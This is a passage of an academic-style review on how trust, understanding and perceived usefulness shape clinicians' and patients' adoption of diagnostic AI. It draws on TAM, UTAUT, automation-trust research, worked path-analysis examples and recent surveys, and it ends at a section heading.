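# Trust, Perceived Usefulness and the Adoption of Diagnostic AI in Health Care: The Technology Acceptance Framework and Its Evidence

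## Technology acceptance models and diagnostic AI

Diagnostic AI is software that uses machine learning to suggest or make a diagnosis, either for a clinician or directly for a patient. Some systems mark a suspicious patch on a scan, while others question a patient, choose tests and name a disease. These systems change medical care only if people use them, so many researchers have studied why clinicians and patients do or do not adopt them. Much of this research relies on questionnaires, many of which are derived from the technology acceptance model (TAM) of 1989 and the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (UTAUT) of 2003. Information systems specialists first built both models for ordinary workplace software.

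Researchers in this field often explain adoption as the result of a sequence. People who understand how a system reaches its output (comprehension) come to trust it, and that trust leads them to expect that it will improve their work (perceived usefulness). Because they expect this, they intend to use the system, and the intention leads to adoption, which means actual and continued use.

A hospital might offer a radiologist AI software that reads chest X-rays. On one film, the software outlines a shadow in the left lung and gives a probability of pneumonia. If the sequence holds, she sees why it picked out that shadow, comes to trust it, concludes that it would help her miss fewer pneumonias, says she will use it, and a year later still uses it for every film. But understanding the software well might make her trust it less. She might trust it but find it useless because she would have spotted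 the shadow anyway. Or she might use it every day without trusting it because the hospital built it into her viewing screen. Usefulness may also come before trust, if she starts to trust the software only after months of useful results.

Adoption also differs from reliance, which means acting on the AI's advice in a particular case, whether the advice is right or wrong. A radiologist who has adopted the software may still often reject its advice.

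### What diagnostic AI can do in late 2026

Perceived usefulness is a belief about performance, and the performance of diagnostic AI has risen fast. Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO in *Science* on 22 October 2026 and announced it the same day in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). The system named the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026). Physicians scored 36% on these cases with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

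The test resembles a consultation more than a written exam. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earlier version works. Each case opens with two or three sentences about the patient. The physician or the AI then asks questions and orders tests before giving a single final diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file acts as gatekeeper and releases a finding only when explicitly asked for it. If the published case has no result for a test, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible one, because "not available" would hint that the test doesn't help with the diagnosis. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses flagged eight as potentially problematic and judged that none of them gave the diagnosis away. A second language model grades the final diagnosis from one to five. A four or a five counts as correct,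 on the reasoning that treatment would then stay largely the same.

Inside MAI-DxO, a single language model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, another picks the tests that best separate them, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. The remaining two watch costs and check for errors. In the 2025 version, the panel reduced costs much more than it raised accuracy. Nori and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 model reached 78.6% accuracy at an estimated $7,850 per case when working alone, and 79.9% at $2,397 with the panel. Dmytro Syzov (2026) reported in the Ukrainian article *Microsoft Says Its AI Outperforms Doctors' Diagnosis in Complex Cases* that much of the improvement in the 2026 results came from stronger underlying models, and that the best scores came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This kind of diagnostic ability will probably keep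 improving as language models become more capable in general.

Other results from 2026 fit this picture, with one qualification. *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (Angelo, 2026) reported that an older OpenAI model, o1-preview, could outperform physicians at diagnosing emergency room cases, according to a team from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (HealthDay, 2026) summarised a study by Arya Rao and colleagues, also at Harvard, which found language models highly accurate on the final diagnosis but weaker at drawing up a differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that could explain the patient's symptoms. A clinician who wants a second opinion early in a case may need that list most.

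The Microsoft figures come from simulated cases, and the physicians worked alone, although specialists or whole teams would normally handle cases this hard. The study did not measure patient outcomes. EconoTimes reported that Microsoft plans a hospital study with Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'.

Under that plan, patients are the users. Clinicians are the other main group of users, and most of the theory concerns them. They typically encounter diagnostic AI as decision support, software that analyses a patient's data and gives advice on that one case. Hospitals and clinics also adopt systems, by buying them and fitting them into daily work, but TAM and UTAUT model the individual user.

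### The technology acceptance model

Fred Davis, an American information systems researcher, proposed that two beliefs largely determine whether people accept a computer system. Perceived usefulness is the degree to which a person believes that using the system would enhance their job performance. Perceived ease of use is the degree to which they believe that using it would be free of effort. Because both are beliefs, doctors' ratings of a system's usefulness may not match its accuracy. They can underrate a highly accurate system if they have never seen its results, or overrate a poor one if they have seen only its promotional material.

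Davis's first aim was to measure these beliefs properly. In *Perceived usefulness, perceived ease of use, and user acceptance of information technology*, Davis (1989) complained that researchers mostly used unvalidated questions and did not know how the answers related to actual use. He wrote questionnaire items from his two definitions, checked whether they covered the concepts, and tested their reliability. Ease of use correlated at 0.45 with current use of a system in his first study and at 0.59 with future use in his second. Usefulness correlated more strongly with use in both. Based on his regressions, Davis suggested that ease of use may be a cause of usefulness rather than a separate influence on use. For example, if a radiologist needs six clicks to see the AI's reading, the reading saves her less time.

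The skeleton of TAM came from social psychology. Marikyan and Papagiannidis (2023), in *Technology Acceptance Model*, name the theory of reasoned action as its parent. In that theory, which Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen developed for behaviour in general, people do what they intend to do, and their intentions depend on two things: their attitude towards the behaviour, and the subjective norm, which is their sense of what people important to them think they should do. Davis kept the step from intention to behaviour and put his two beliefs about the technology in front of it. Drawn as a diagram, TAM has these arrows:

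- from perceived ease of use to perceived usefulness;
- from both beliefs to the intention to use the system, in the early versions partly by way of a general attitude towards using it;
- from intention to actual use.

Anything else, such as training or the design of the screen, acts from outside through the two beliefs.

Davis, Richard Bagozzi and Paul Warshaw compared TAM with its parent theory in a 14-week study, *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (1989). By the end, usefulness explained more than half of the variation in intention between people. Ease of use had a small effect that faded over the weeks, and subjective norms had none. Attitude carried only part of the effect of usefulness and ease of use on intention, which is one reason many later versions of the model omit it. Intention correlated with use at 0.63, so even in this favourable case it accounted for about 40% (0.63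 squared) of the variation in use.

Both TAM and the theory of reasoned action assume that people are free to act on their intentions. Hospital doctors often are not, because their department may not have bought the software or may require them to use it.

### UTAUT and its relation to TAM

In 2003, Viswanath Venkatesh, Michael Morris, Gordon Davis and Fred Davis merged eight of the many competing models, including TAM and the theory of reasoned action, into the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (UTAUT). Two of its four predictors are TAM's perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use under new names.

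| UTAUT | Nearest term in the original TAM | For the radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy | Perceived usefulness | She believes the AI reading would improve her work |
| Effort expectancy | Perceived ease of use | She believes the software would take little effort |
| Social influence | None (the parent theory has the subjective norm) | She believes colleagues, managers or professional bodies want her to use it |
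| Facilitating conditions | None | She believes the hospital provides the equipment, training and support she needs |

In the model, performance expectancy, effort expectancy and social influence affect the intention to use a technology, and intention affects use. Facilitating conditions affect use directly, because a missing licence or a slow network can stop even a determined user.

UTAUT also has four moderators, which change how strongly its factors affect intention and use: age, gender, experience with the system, and whether use is voluntary. *Predictors of Health Care Practitioners' Intention to Use AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Dingel, Kleine and colleagues, 2024) sets out the effect each should have if the theory holds for diagnostic AI and similar tools. Performance expectancy should matter more for younger users and for men, while effort expectancy and social influence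 should matter more for older users and for women. Experience should weaken the effects of effort expectancy and social influence, and strengthen the link between facilitating conditions and use. Social influence should matter more where use is mandatory, because managers can then reward use or punish non-use.

Venkatesh and his co-authors explained about 70% of the variance in intention and about half of the variance in use in their own data. Critics replied that the model had to be complex to reach those figures. Bagozzi, who had helped to test TAM in 1989, counted 41 independent variables for predicting intention and at least eight for predicting behaviour. He wrote in 2007 that research on technology adoption was nearing "a stage of chaos". Others pointed out that the model explains this much variance only when the moderators are included.

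The original UTAUT fits patients badly, because they do not use a diagnostic app to improve their job performance. In 2012 Venkatesh and two colleagues published a consumer version, UTAUT2, which adds enjoyment, value for money and habit. It also drops voluntariness as a moderator and adds a direct path from facilitating conditions to intention.

### Trust and comprehension

The original TAM and UTAUT include neither trust nor comprehension, so the first two steps of the sequence come from other work. Researchers added trust later, notably in studies of online shopping. Dingel and colleagues explain that trust is worth adding for diagnostic AI because users often cannot see how the software reaches a recommendation, and a wrong recommendation can do great harm.

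Some studies measure trust as a willingness to depend on a system, and others as the belief that the system is dependable. Studies also differ in whether they measure initial trust, which people form before they have any experience with the system, or knowledge-based trust, which can form once they have some. Many surveys of diagnostic AI can measure only initial trust because their respondents have never used the product. One such survey included the item "I believe AI could provide completely accurate diagnosis assistant service", which Dingel and colleagues quote as typical. Agreement with this item indicates trust, but also something close to performance expectancy.

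Comprehension here means a user's understanding of how a system reaches its output. Researchers either ask people to rate their own understanding or test it. The two measures can give different results, since people may feel they understand a system but describe it incorrectly. Comprehension also differs from ease of use, because a radiologist can find software easy to operate without knowing why it outlined a particular shadow on a scan.

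### How researchers build and read an acceptance survey

A typical study asks several hundred people to rate their agreement with a list of statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 or 7 (strongly agree). Each concept has several statements, or items, because odd wording or a moment's inattention can easily distort a single answer. In the simplest case, the researcher averages each person's answers to the three or four trust items and uses the average as their trust score.

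The researcher then checks that the items for one concept go together. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. When the items vary about equally, it depends only on their number, k, and on the average correlation between them, r:

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Three trust items with an average correlation of 0.6 give an alpha of 1.8 / 2.2, or about 0.82. Researchers conventionally accept values above roughly 0.7. Six items with the same average correlation would give 0.90, so a longer questionnaire raises alpha even if its items are no better. A high alpha shows that people answer the items consistently, but not that the items measure trust rather than a related concept.

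Next come the correlations between concepts. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Suppose that a survey of radiologists, invented here for the arithmetic, gives these three:

- trust and perceived usefulness: 0.60
- perceived usefulness and intention: 0.70
- trust and intention: 0.50

The researcher proposes that trust raises perceived usefulness, that perceived usefulness raises intention to use the AI, and that trust may also raise intention directly. These three effects, drawn as arrows, form a small structural equation model, which is a set of linked regressions fitted to the correlations among the variables. Each arrow has a path coefficient, which is how much the variable it points to changes when the variable it starts from rises by one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) and the other predictors of the same outcome stay fixed.

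Only trust points to usefulness, so the first path is just the correlation, 0.60. Two arrows point to intention, and the calculation has to separate them. For the path from usefulness to intention, it removes the part of their correlation that runs through trust:

(0.70 − 0.60 × 0.50) / (1 − 0.60²) = 0.40 / 0.64 = 0.625

The same calculation for the direct path from trust to intention gives (0.50 − 0.60 × 0.70) / 0.64, or 0.125, so little of their 0.50 correlation remains when usefulness is held fixed.

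The rest is the indirect effect, the part that passes through usefulness. It equals the product of the two paths, 0.60 × 0.625 = 0.375. Adding the direct path of 0.125 gives the original 0.50. Researchers call this pattern mediation, and in a published study they would usually report it in a sentence such as "usefulness partially mediates the effect of trust on intention". To judge whether the product differs from zero by more than chance, they commonly draw thousands of random resamples from their respondents, recompute the product each time and look at the spread. Dingel and colleagues report from their pooled studies that performance expectancy and effort expectancy mediated the link between facilitating conditions and intention.

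Full structural equation models treat trust as a latent variable that survey answers measure with error, and they correct for that error. If the trust and usefulness scales both have an alpha of 0.82, a correlation of 0.60 between the scores becomes about 0.73 between the latent variables. Path coefficients from these models therefore tend to be larger than those from simple averages, and comparing the two directly can mislead.

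Researchers also report model fit, which is how closely the correlations implied by a model match those in the data. In the example, a model without the direct arrow from trust to intention implies a correlation between them of 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42. The correlation in the survey was 0.50, and the gap of 0.08 is evidence against the simpler model. Restoring the direct arrow makes the match perfect, but only because three paths can reproduce any three correlations. The calculation also cannot show which way the arrows should point. The correlation of 0.60 between trust and usefulness has no direction, and the researcher chose to draw the arrow from trust to usefulness before calculating anything.

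## The theory that understanding builds trust and trust makes a tool seem useful

Researchers first added trust to TAM to explain why people buy from websites. An online shop is a piece of software, so its usefulness and ease of use should affect whether people use it. It is also a business whose customers pay before they receive anything, so trust should matter too. Two papers from early 2003 combined these ideas. Pavlou (2003), in *Consumer Acceptance of Electronic Commerce*, added trust and perceived risk to TAM and tested the result on 103 students and 155 online consumers. Gefen, Karahanna and Straub (2003), in *Trust and TAM in Online Shopping*, argued at length that trust affects perceived usefulness. Later arguments about diagnostic AI often have the same structure, with diagnostic software in place of the shop.

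### Why trust should make a shop seem useful

Gefen and colleagues define trust as a set of beliefs that the seller is honest, cares about its customers, knows its business and behaves predictably. They argue that a shopping website offers some benefits at once and others later. A good search function finds the right book in seconds, but the book arrives days later. By then the buyer has already paid and has little power to force delivery, so the later benefits depend on the seller's honesty and competence. A buyer who expects the shop to keep the money and not send the book will therefore find even a fast search of little use.

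This argument draws on social exchange theory, a sociological account of dealings in which no contract fully guarantees the reward. People still weigh costs against rewards, but the reward they expect depends on how much they trust the other party. Trust also saves them the effort of monitoring that party.

Gefen and colleagues' model also links trust directly to intention. For this link they draw on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who saw trust as a way of coping with the unpredictability of other people. Customers cannot work out everything a seller might do with a credit card number, but if they trust the seller, they rule out the worst possibilities and buy.

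The path from familiarity to trust comes closest to the claim that understanding builds trust. Familiarity in this paper includes how well customers understand the site's procedures, such as when and how to enter their card details. Familiarity can build trust because past purchases that went well are evidence that the seller is reliable, and because customers who know the procedures are less likely to mistake an ordinary step for a trick. Both effects depend on the seller being honest. Gefen and colleagues worded their hypothesis to reflect this, and they expected familiarity with a dishonest seller to lower trust.

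Ease of use should also raise trust. Customers can see what is happening at each step on a clear site, and they tend to take this as a sign of fair treatment. A clear site also suggests that the seller has invested in the relationship, whereas a needlessly confusing one may look like an attempt to hide something.

### The survey of 213 students

Gefen and colleagues gave their questionnaire to 400 students at a business school in the mid-Atlantic United States. They discarded the answers of students who had never bought books or CDs online, which left 213. Each student rated the online shop where they had last bought a book or CD. The researchers chose these products because they are low-risk purchases that require relatively little trust. They reasoned that if trust mattered even for these purchases, it should matter in general.

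These are the path coefficients that Gefen and colleagues reported for the arrows most relevant to diagnostic AI:

- from ease of use to usefulness: 0.55
- from usefulness to intention: 0.40
- from ease of use to trust: 0.28
- from trust to usefulness: 0.26
- from trust to intention: 0.26
- from familiarity to ease of use: 0.25
- from familiarity to trust: −0.01

All except the last were statistically significant. Guarantees and other safety nets (path coefficient 0.37) and a site that looked and worked like other shopping sites (0.33) predicted trust more strongly than familiarity or ease of use did.

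The path from trust to usefulness fits the theory, but most of trust's effect on intention was direct. The indirect effect through usefulness is 0.26 × 0.40, or about 0.10, compared with a direct effect of 0.26. The effect of familiarity through ease of use, trust and usefulness is smaller still, at 0.25 × 0.28 × 0.26 × 0.40, or about 0.007. Multiplying coefficients this small makes the effect of a long sequence weak, even when every link is statistically significant.

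The researchers were surprised to find no path from familiarity to trust, because earlier work had found one. In a follow-up model with only familiarity, trust and intention, familiarity predicted trust with a coefficient of 0.49. They concluded that familiarity raises trust indirectly, through the other variables in the full model.

Their published figures support only part of that conclusion. The full model has only one indirect path from familiarity to trust, through ease of use, and its effect is 0.25 × 0.28 = 0.07. The correlation between familiarity and trust was 0.48. Most of the difference arises because students who knew a shop well also tended to find its site typical and its guarantees reassuring, and both impressions predicted trust. The model does not establish whether familiarity caused those impressions or was only correlated with them.

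Gefen and colleagues collected all their data at one point in time and accept that "causality can only be inferred through the theory". The direction of the causal links in their model therefore depends on their theoretical arguments, which are about shops.

### Replacing the seller with software

In a footnote that limits how widely the reasons apply, Gefen and colleagues exclude trust in a technology from their definition because it "lacks the essential elements of integrity and benevolence". Likewise, three of the five questionnaire statements about trust in their final analysis described the seller as honest, caring and not opportunistic. Those three statements don't make literal sense when applied to software that marks shadows on an X-ray.

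The most influential general theory of trust has a similar limit. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. The other party must appear to act "with volition", that is, by choice. Three perceived qualities make it trustworthy:

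- ability, meaning skill in a particular domain;
- benevolence, meaning a wish to do the trusting person good, apart from any profit;
- integrity, meaning adherence to principles that the trusting person accepts.

Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust from both predictability and cooperation. A boss who punishes everyone who brings bad news is predictable, but employees will not risk bringing any. People may cooperate without trust when someone else controls the risk. By this account, a radiologist who uses AI software because her department requires it, and who rereads every film herself, does not need to trust it.

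Some of the shop argument still applies when she does depend on the software. The AI reading appears on her screen at once, so no one has to deliver anything later, but she can't yet tell whether the marked shadow is pneumonia. She may find out days later or never. The reading's value depends on something she can't check at the time, just as the website's value depends on whether the book will arrive. This part of the argument requires only that she believe the software is accurate.

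The part about cheating applies to the people behind the software. The manufacturer could exaggerate its accuracy or misuse patients' data, and the hospital could use its records to judge her performance. She might trust the software but not the company, or the reverse. If a survey asks whether she trusts "AI", her answer doesn't show which of these she means.

Limiting trust to accuracy and reliability also makes it similar to perceived usefulness. If a radiologist believes that the software reads films well, she already has much of the reason to believe that it would improve her work. She could still think it accurate but not useful, for example if she would have found every shadow without it. Whether questionnaires can measure that difference is a separate question.

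Researchers have extended the idea of trust to software in two ways. One is to argue that people treat software as if it had a character. *Trust In and Adoption of Online Recommendation Agents* (Benbasat and Wang, 2005) reports a laboratory experiment with programs that advise shoppers on what to buy. People perceived benevolence and integrity in these programs and treated them as "social actors". The results also supported the combined trust and TAM model. The experiment is relevant to diagnostic AI because diagnostic systems also give advice on a particular case. People may be more likely to perceive a character in conversational systems, such as those in the Microsoft study, than in software that marks a scan.

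The other way is to redefine trust so that it can apply to software. McKnight, Carter and colleagues (2011), in *Trust in a specific technology*, argued that trust in the technology itself shapes people's beliefs and behaviour, and developed definitions and measures for it. This line of research replaces ability, benevolence and integrity with functionality, helpfulness and reliability. Software can be reliable without having intentions. *Degrees of Humanness in Technology* (2011) observed that both sets of measures seemed to work, and that researchers did not know when to use each one. Lankton and McKnight (2008), in *Do People Trust Facebook as a Technology or as a "Person"?*, had raised the same problem for social networks.

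An earlier study, *Trust in Technology* (Thatcher, Arsal and McKnight, 2004), connected trust in software to TAM. It distinguished trust in a technology from trust in its vendor, and its analysis suggested that trust in the technology directly affects both perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use. A year before, Gefen and colleagues had modelled ease of use as affecting trust instead.

### The move into health care

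Health researchers first applied the link to systems that store patients' information. Egea and Román, in *Building Physicians’ Trust In e-Health*, added perceived risk, information integrity and institutional trust to TAM to explain whether physicians accept electronic health records. Institutional trust had strong direct effects on perceived usefulness, perceived ease of use and attitude towards the records. This setting is still fairly close to the online shop, because physicians depend on organisations to keep the records accurate and confidential. Du and Sturgill (2022), in *Determinants of Health Professionals’ Intention to Adopt Electronic Health Record Systems*, later built a model from UTAUT and a theory of health behaviour, and found that trust significantly influenced adoption.

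With diagnostic AI, the main risk is a wrong diagnosis, and explanations play the role that familiarity played in the shop model. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), a paper on breast cancer diagnosis, argues that clinicians are sceptical because many AI systems produce results without clear reasoning. Systems that explain their recommendations are, on this argument, more likely to earn trust and become part of clinical work.

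Gefen and colleagues studied customers who had already bought from the shop, and they expected trust to form differently in people without that experience. Survey respondents who have never used diagnostic AI have no history of successful dealings with it, so they have to base their trust on an explanation or a product description.

### Whether understanding builds trust

The main theory of how understanding builds trust comes from research on automation in aircraft, ships and factories. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See reviewed why people rely on automatic systems too much or too little. Their examples include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its crew failed to notice a navigation fault, and paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers that might have helped them.

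Lee and See describe three kinds of information on which people base their trust in automation: what the system does and how reliably (performance), how it works (process), and why its designers built it (purpose). Comprehension belongs under process, so it is only one of several bases of trust. An operator can also infer process from performance, for instance by noticing that the software fails only on blurred films and guessing why.

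In their account, people tend to trust automation if they can understand its algorithms and if those algorithms seem able to achieve their goals in the situation. If a radiologist learns that her software partly relies on a hospital label in the corner of each film, she understands it better but has good reason to trust it less. The original hypothesis about familiarity had a restriction like the second condition, since it applied only to honest sellers.

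Another, more basic difficulty is that trust may make up for missing knowledge, in which case someone with complete knowledge would not need it. Lee and See argue that trust guides people's reliance on automation when its complexity makes full understanding impractical. Luhmann's view of trust, which Gefen and colleagues adopted, is similar. A radiologist who could check each step of the software's reasoning would judge whether the reading was right without needing to trust the software.

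Defenders of the first link can reply that real explanations are never complete. An explanation might show that the software looked at the lung and not at the label, but leave thousands of calculations unexplained. Seeing that the software looked in the right place gives the radiologist some reason to rely on the rest. Wang and Benbasat (2007), in *Recommendation Agents for Electronic Commerce*, reasoned similarly about shopping advice. They identified features of recommendation programs that hinder trust, proposed explanations as a remedy, and tested three types of explanation. This version of the link is plausible, but it predicts that trust will rise only when the explanation reveals something reassuring.

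Lee and See cite field research by the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff, who found that the trust of workers adapting to new technology depended first on trial and error, then on understanding how the technology worked, and finally on faith. In that progression, people use the system before they understand it, which complicates the order the theory proposes.

Lee and See also differ from most acceptance research in their goal, which is trust that matches what a system can do. They call this calibration. Too much trust leads people to rely on the system when it is wrong, and too little leads them to ignore it when it is right. A good explanation might lower trust in a weak system. It might also make trust more specific without changing its average level, as when a radiologist learns to trust the software on pneumonia but not on rib fractures. A survey that measures only overall trust would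 not detect that improvement.

### Definitions of trust and the order of beliefs

Some of the disagreement about order arises because researchers use "trust" to mean different things. In the theory of reasoned action, on which TAM is based, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions shape behaviour. Researchers have placed trust at three points in this sequence.

| Source | What trust is | Natural position |
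|---|---|---|
| Gefen and colleagues | A set of beliefs about the seller | Alongside usefulness, and able to influence it |
| Lee and See | An attitude that rests on beliefs | After beliefs about what the system can do |
| Mayer and colleagues | A willingness to be vulnerable | Close to intention |

The belief that software improves one's work would normally come before trust as Lee and See define it. The same is true of trust as Mayer and colleagues define it, since people become willing to depend on a tool partly because they expect to gain from it. Gefen and colleagues wrote that they use the term intended behaviour for what Mayer and colleagues call trust. A researcher who measures trust as willingness to depend on a tool, and then models it as a cause of perceived usefulness, therefore needs a different argument from the one Gefen and colleagues make.

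Benamati, Fuller and colleagues (2010) found in *Clarifying the Integration of Trust and TAM in E-Commerce Environments* that earlier studies combining trust with TAM had left out important variables and proposed different causal relationships among those they included. They wanted researchers to bring back the distinction between beliefs and attitudes. That would settle some disputes about causal order, but others concern what happens as people get to know a system.

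### Usefulness before trust

People often come to trust a tool because they have found it useful. A radiologist might try the software on a month of films, find that it catches two pneumonias she had missed, and start to trust it. Lee and See's theory allows for this, since performance is one of the bases of trust and operators tend to trust automation that reliably achieves their goals. Wang and Benbasat (2016), in *Empirical Assessment of Alternative Designs for Enhancing Different Types of Trusting Beliefs*, likewise treated the quality of a program's advice and the mental effort of using it as possible sources of users' beliefs about its competence, integrity and benevolence.

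This order works best for people who have used the system, because someone who has only read about it has no results of their own to judge by. A defender of the trust-first order can also object that the radiologist found the software useful over the month of films only because she already accepted that its extra findings were real. She had to confirm them by other means, such as later scans or laboratory tests. If confirmation is quick, she can judge the software useful before she trusts it, but if it is slow or never arrives, her judgment may depend on trust.

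### Trust and usefulness side by side

Trust and usefulness might also affect intention separately, without either affecting the other. Benbasat and Wang found that both mattered for recommendation programs: people valued the programs' usefulness as "tools" and trusted them as "virtual assistants". Gefen and colleagues also described trust and the TAM beliefs as distinct sets that each contribute separately, although their model included effects between the two sets.

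Trust and perceived usefulness do not always go together. A radiologist may distrust the software's diagnoses and still find it useful for sorting films, so that she reads the most suspicious ones first. A colleague in a clinic with few patients may trust it fully but see no use for it. But if neither belief influences the other, it is harder to explain why they go together so often. Their correlation was 0.57 in the survey of online shoppers, so something else would have to raise both.

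### Accuracy and colleagues as common causes

Observed accuracy could produce both trust and perceived usefulness. A radiologist who sees the software get 50 films right in a row may conclude that it is dependable and that it would help her. Neither belief caused the other, since both come from seeing the same 50 results.

Colleagues can have the same effect without any change in the software. If a respected senior radiologist says that the system found a cancer she had missed, her juniors may trust it more and find it more useful. Lee and See say that reputation and gossip influence trust, particularly among people with no direct experience. Gefen and colleagues similarly expected new customers to turn to the opinions of people they trust, but left social norms out of their model because their respondents already knew the shops. That omission would be harder to justify in a study of clinicians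 who have never used diagnostic AI.

Personality could also be a common cause of trust and perceived usefulness. Mayer and colleagues propose that people differ in a stable tendency to trust others, which matters most before they have information about a particular party. A clinician who is generally optimistic about new technology might give favourable answers to every question about an unfamiliar system. In that case, the measured link between trust and perceived usefulness would mostly reflect differences between people, and a hospital that raised trust in its software would not make the software seem more useful.

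### Use before trust and usefulness

TAM treats use as the result of people's beliefs about a system, but use can also change those beliefs. Lee and See describe a loop in which relying on a system gives people information about it, which then changes their trust. They cite a study in which pilots, who were accustomed to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. Zuboff found greater trust and acceptance among operators who already had experience with computers. Neither comparison shows that use caused the difference, because people who are comfortable with automation may be more likely to choose jobs that involve it.

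The loop can also keep people from learning how well a tool works. A radiologist who distrusts the software and always closes its window never sees how accurate it is, so her distrust persists even if the software improves. If the hospital builds the AI reading into her viewing screen, she sees its results every day whether she trusts it or not. Her opinion of the software may then rise or fall to better match its actual performance.

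### What each order predicts

Each order implies a different result when a developer changes the software. The table is based on the assumptions that an added explanation reassures users and that they can see any gain in accuracy, since a gain they don't notice cannot change their beliefs.

| Order | Adding an explanation, with accuracy unchanged | Raising accuracy, with explanations unchanged |
|---|---|---|
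| Understanding, then trust, then usefulness | Understanding rises, then trust, then usefulness | Usefulness rises only if trust does |
| Usefulness before trust | Trust rises only if the explanation makes the work better or faster | Usefulness rises, and trust follows |
| Side by side | Trust can rise while usefulness stays the same | Both can rise, by separate routes |
| Common cause | Neither changes, unless users take the explanation as evidence of accuracy | Both rise together |
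| Use first | Little changes until people use the system | Beliefs change among users, but hardly among non-users |

Raising a tool's accuracy is a poor way to tell the orders apart, because trust and perceived usefulness can both rise under every one of them. Researchers would have to measure people often enough to see which belief moved first. Adding an explanation separates the orders better, but explanations often do more than help clinicians understand the tool. Rezaeian and colleagues, for example, treat marking the suspected tumour on an ultrasound image as a level of explanation. The mark also saves the clinician from searching the image, so it could raise perceived usefulness directly. If trust then rose as well, the result would fit both the trust-first and the usefulness-first order.

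A cleaner test would change one belief in a way that should not directly affect the other. A hospital could give clinicians a credible guarantee about how the manufacturer handles patients' data, which should raise trust in the company without making the readings better or faster. If usefulness ratings then rose, that would support the trust-first order. For the reverse test, the hospital could leave the AI's readings unchanged but cut the clicks needed to see them from six to one. Usefulness ratings should then rise. The usefulness-first order predicts that trust will follow, while the strict trust-first sequence does not predict a change in trust. The shop model complicates this second test because it includes a direct effect of ease of use on trust. Researchers would need to check whether clinicians trusted the software more because it helped them more or only because it was easier to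 use.

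## Surveys of clinicians, students and patients

In most studies of trust in medical AI, researchers give participants one questionnaire, once, and estimate path coefficients for relationships they specified in advance. They don't try to change what participants believe or follow participants over time.

Six of the surveys below include both trust and some form of perceived usefulness in a path model, but they order the two differently. One places trust first, four place usefulness first, and one places them side by side. None of the six includes the whole sequence from understanding to trust to usefulness to intention.

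The respondents also differed widely in their experience of AI. Everyone in the DeepSeek survey had used the product within the past two weeks, while the Vietnamese students had probably never used a diagnostic system. The same questionnaire item can therefore mean different things in different samples. The coefficients below are standardised and statistically significant unless otherwise noted.

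### Trust before benefit in the United Arab Emirates

The recent survey closest to the trust-first order comes from the United Arab Emirates. *Acceptance and Readiness for AI Among United Arab Emirates–Based Health Care Practitioners* (Alsalloum, Badr and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 182 people between April and December 2024. Nurses made up 39% of the sample and doctors 18%, and most of the others were dentists, pharmacists and allied health staff. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks, and more than half of the participants worked in Dubai.

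The questionnaire defined AI and then asked about AI in health care generally, rather than about a particular product. Three-quarters of the respondents had no training or experience in AI, and only 42% said they could recognise when software uses it.

The five trust items covered a general tendency to trust technology, the technical competence of AI, its reliability, the user's autonomy, and faith in AI. The scale therefore mixes beliefs about AI with a trait of the respondent, and that trait could also raise perceived usefulness.

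Alsalloum and colleagues placed trust at the start of their model. To justify this they cited Gefen and colleagues' work on online shops, McKnight's work on trust in technology, and an earlier study in which trust was the strongest predictor of clinicians' acceptance of AI. They then estimated these paths:

- from trust to perception (how respondents see AI's impact on their profession and their own preparedness for it): 0.704
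- from trust to perceived benefit: 0.191
- from trust to perceived risk: −0.301
- from trust to acceptance: 0.452
- from perception to acceptance: 0.459
- from perceived benefit to acceptance: 0.168
- from perceived risk to acceptance: −0.140
- from acceptance to readiness to work with AI: 0.874

Alsalloum and colleagues conclude that trust is "a central lever" for acceptance. But in their model, trust has very little effect through benefit, the route that the trust-first theory describes. That indirect effect is 0.191 × 0.168, or about 0.03, out of a total modelled effect of trust on acceptance of about 0.85. More than half of the total is direct, and most of the rest runs through perception. The researchers suggest this is because practitioners who have hardly worked with AI cannot weigh its specific benefits and risks, so they rely on general assurances about its reliability and about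 who is accountable for it. This explanation would fit the sample, but the survey did not compare experienced and inexperienced respondents.

The acceptance scale makes the result harder to interpret. Two of its seven items concern ease of use, and the other five concern usefulness, social influence, control, enjoyment and intention. Part of the estimated effect of trust on acceptance may therefore reflect a link between trust and usefulness. The results do not include a separate estimate of the link between trust and intention.

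The researchers had also hoped to include knowledge of AI in the model as a predictor of perception, benefit and risk. They asked respondents whether they felt well informed and then tested them with four true-or-false statements. About half said that they were well informed. Only 17% correctly rejected the statement that AI outputs are free of biases, and 11% the statement that AI at its core relies on rules that humans define in advance. The knowledge items had such low internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha was 0.14) that the researchers dropped them from the model. The survey therefore provides no evidence on whether understanding AI builds trust, though it illustrates how far self-rated and tested understanding can diverge.

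The model's overall fit to the data is also "moderate to mediocre", in the researchers' words. Its root-mean-square error of approximation, a standard index of misfit, was 0.091, above the limit of 0.05 they had set. They recommend repeating the study with a larger and more representative sample.

### Usefulness before trust among DeepSeek users

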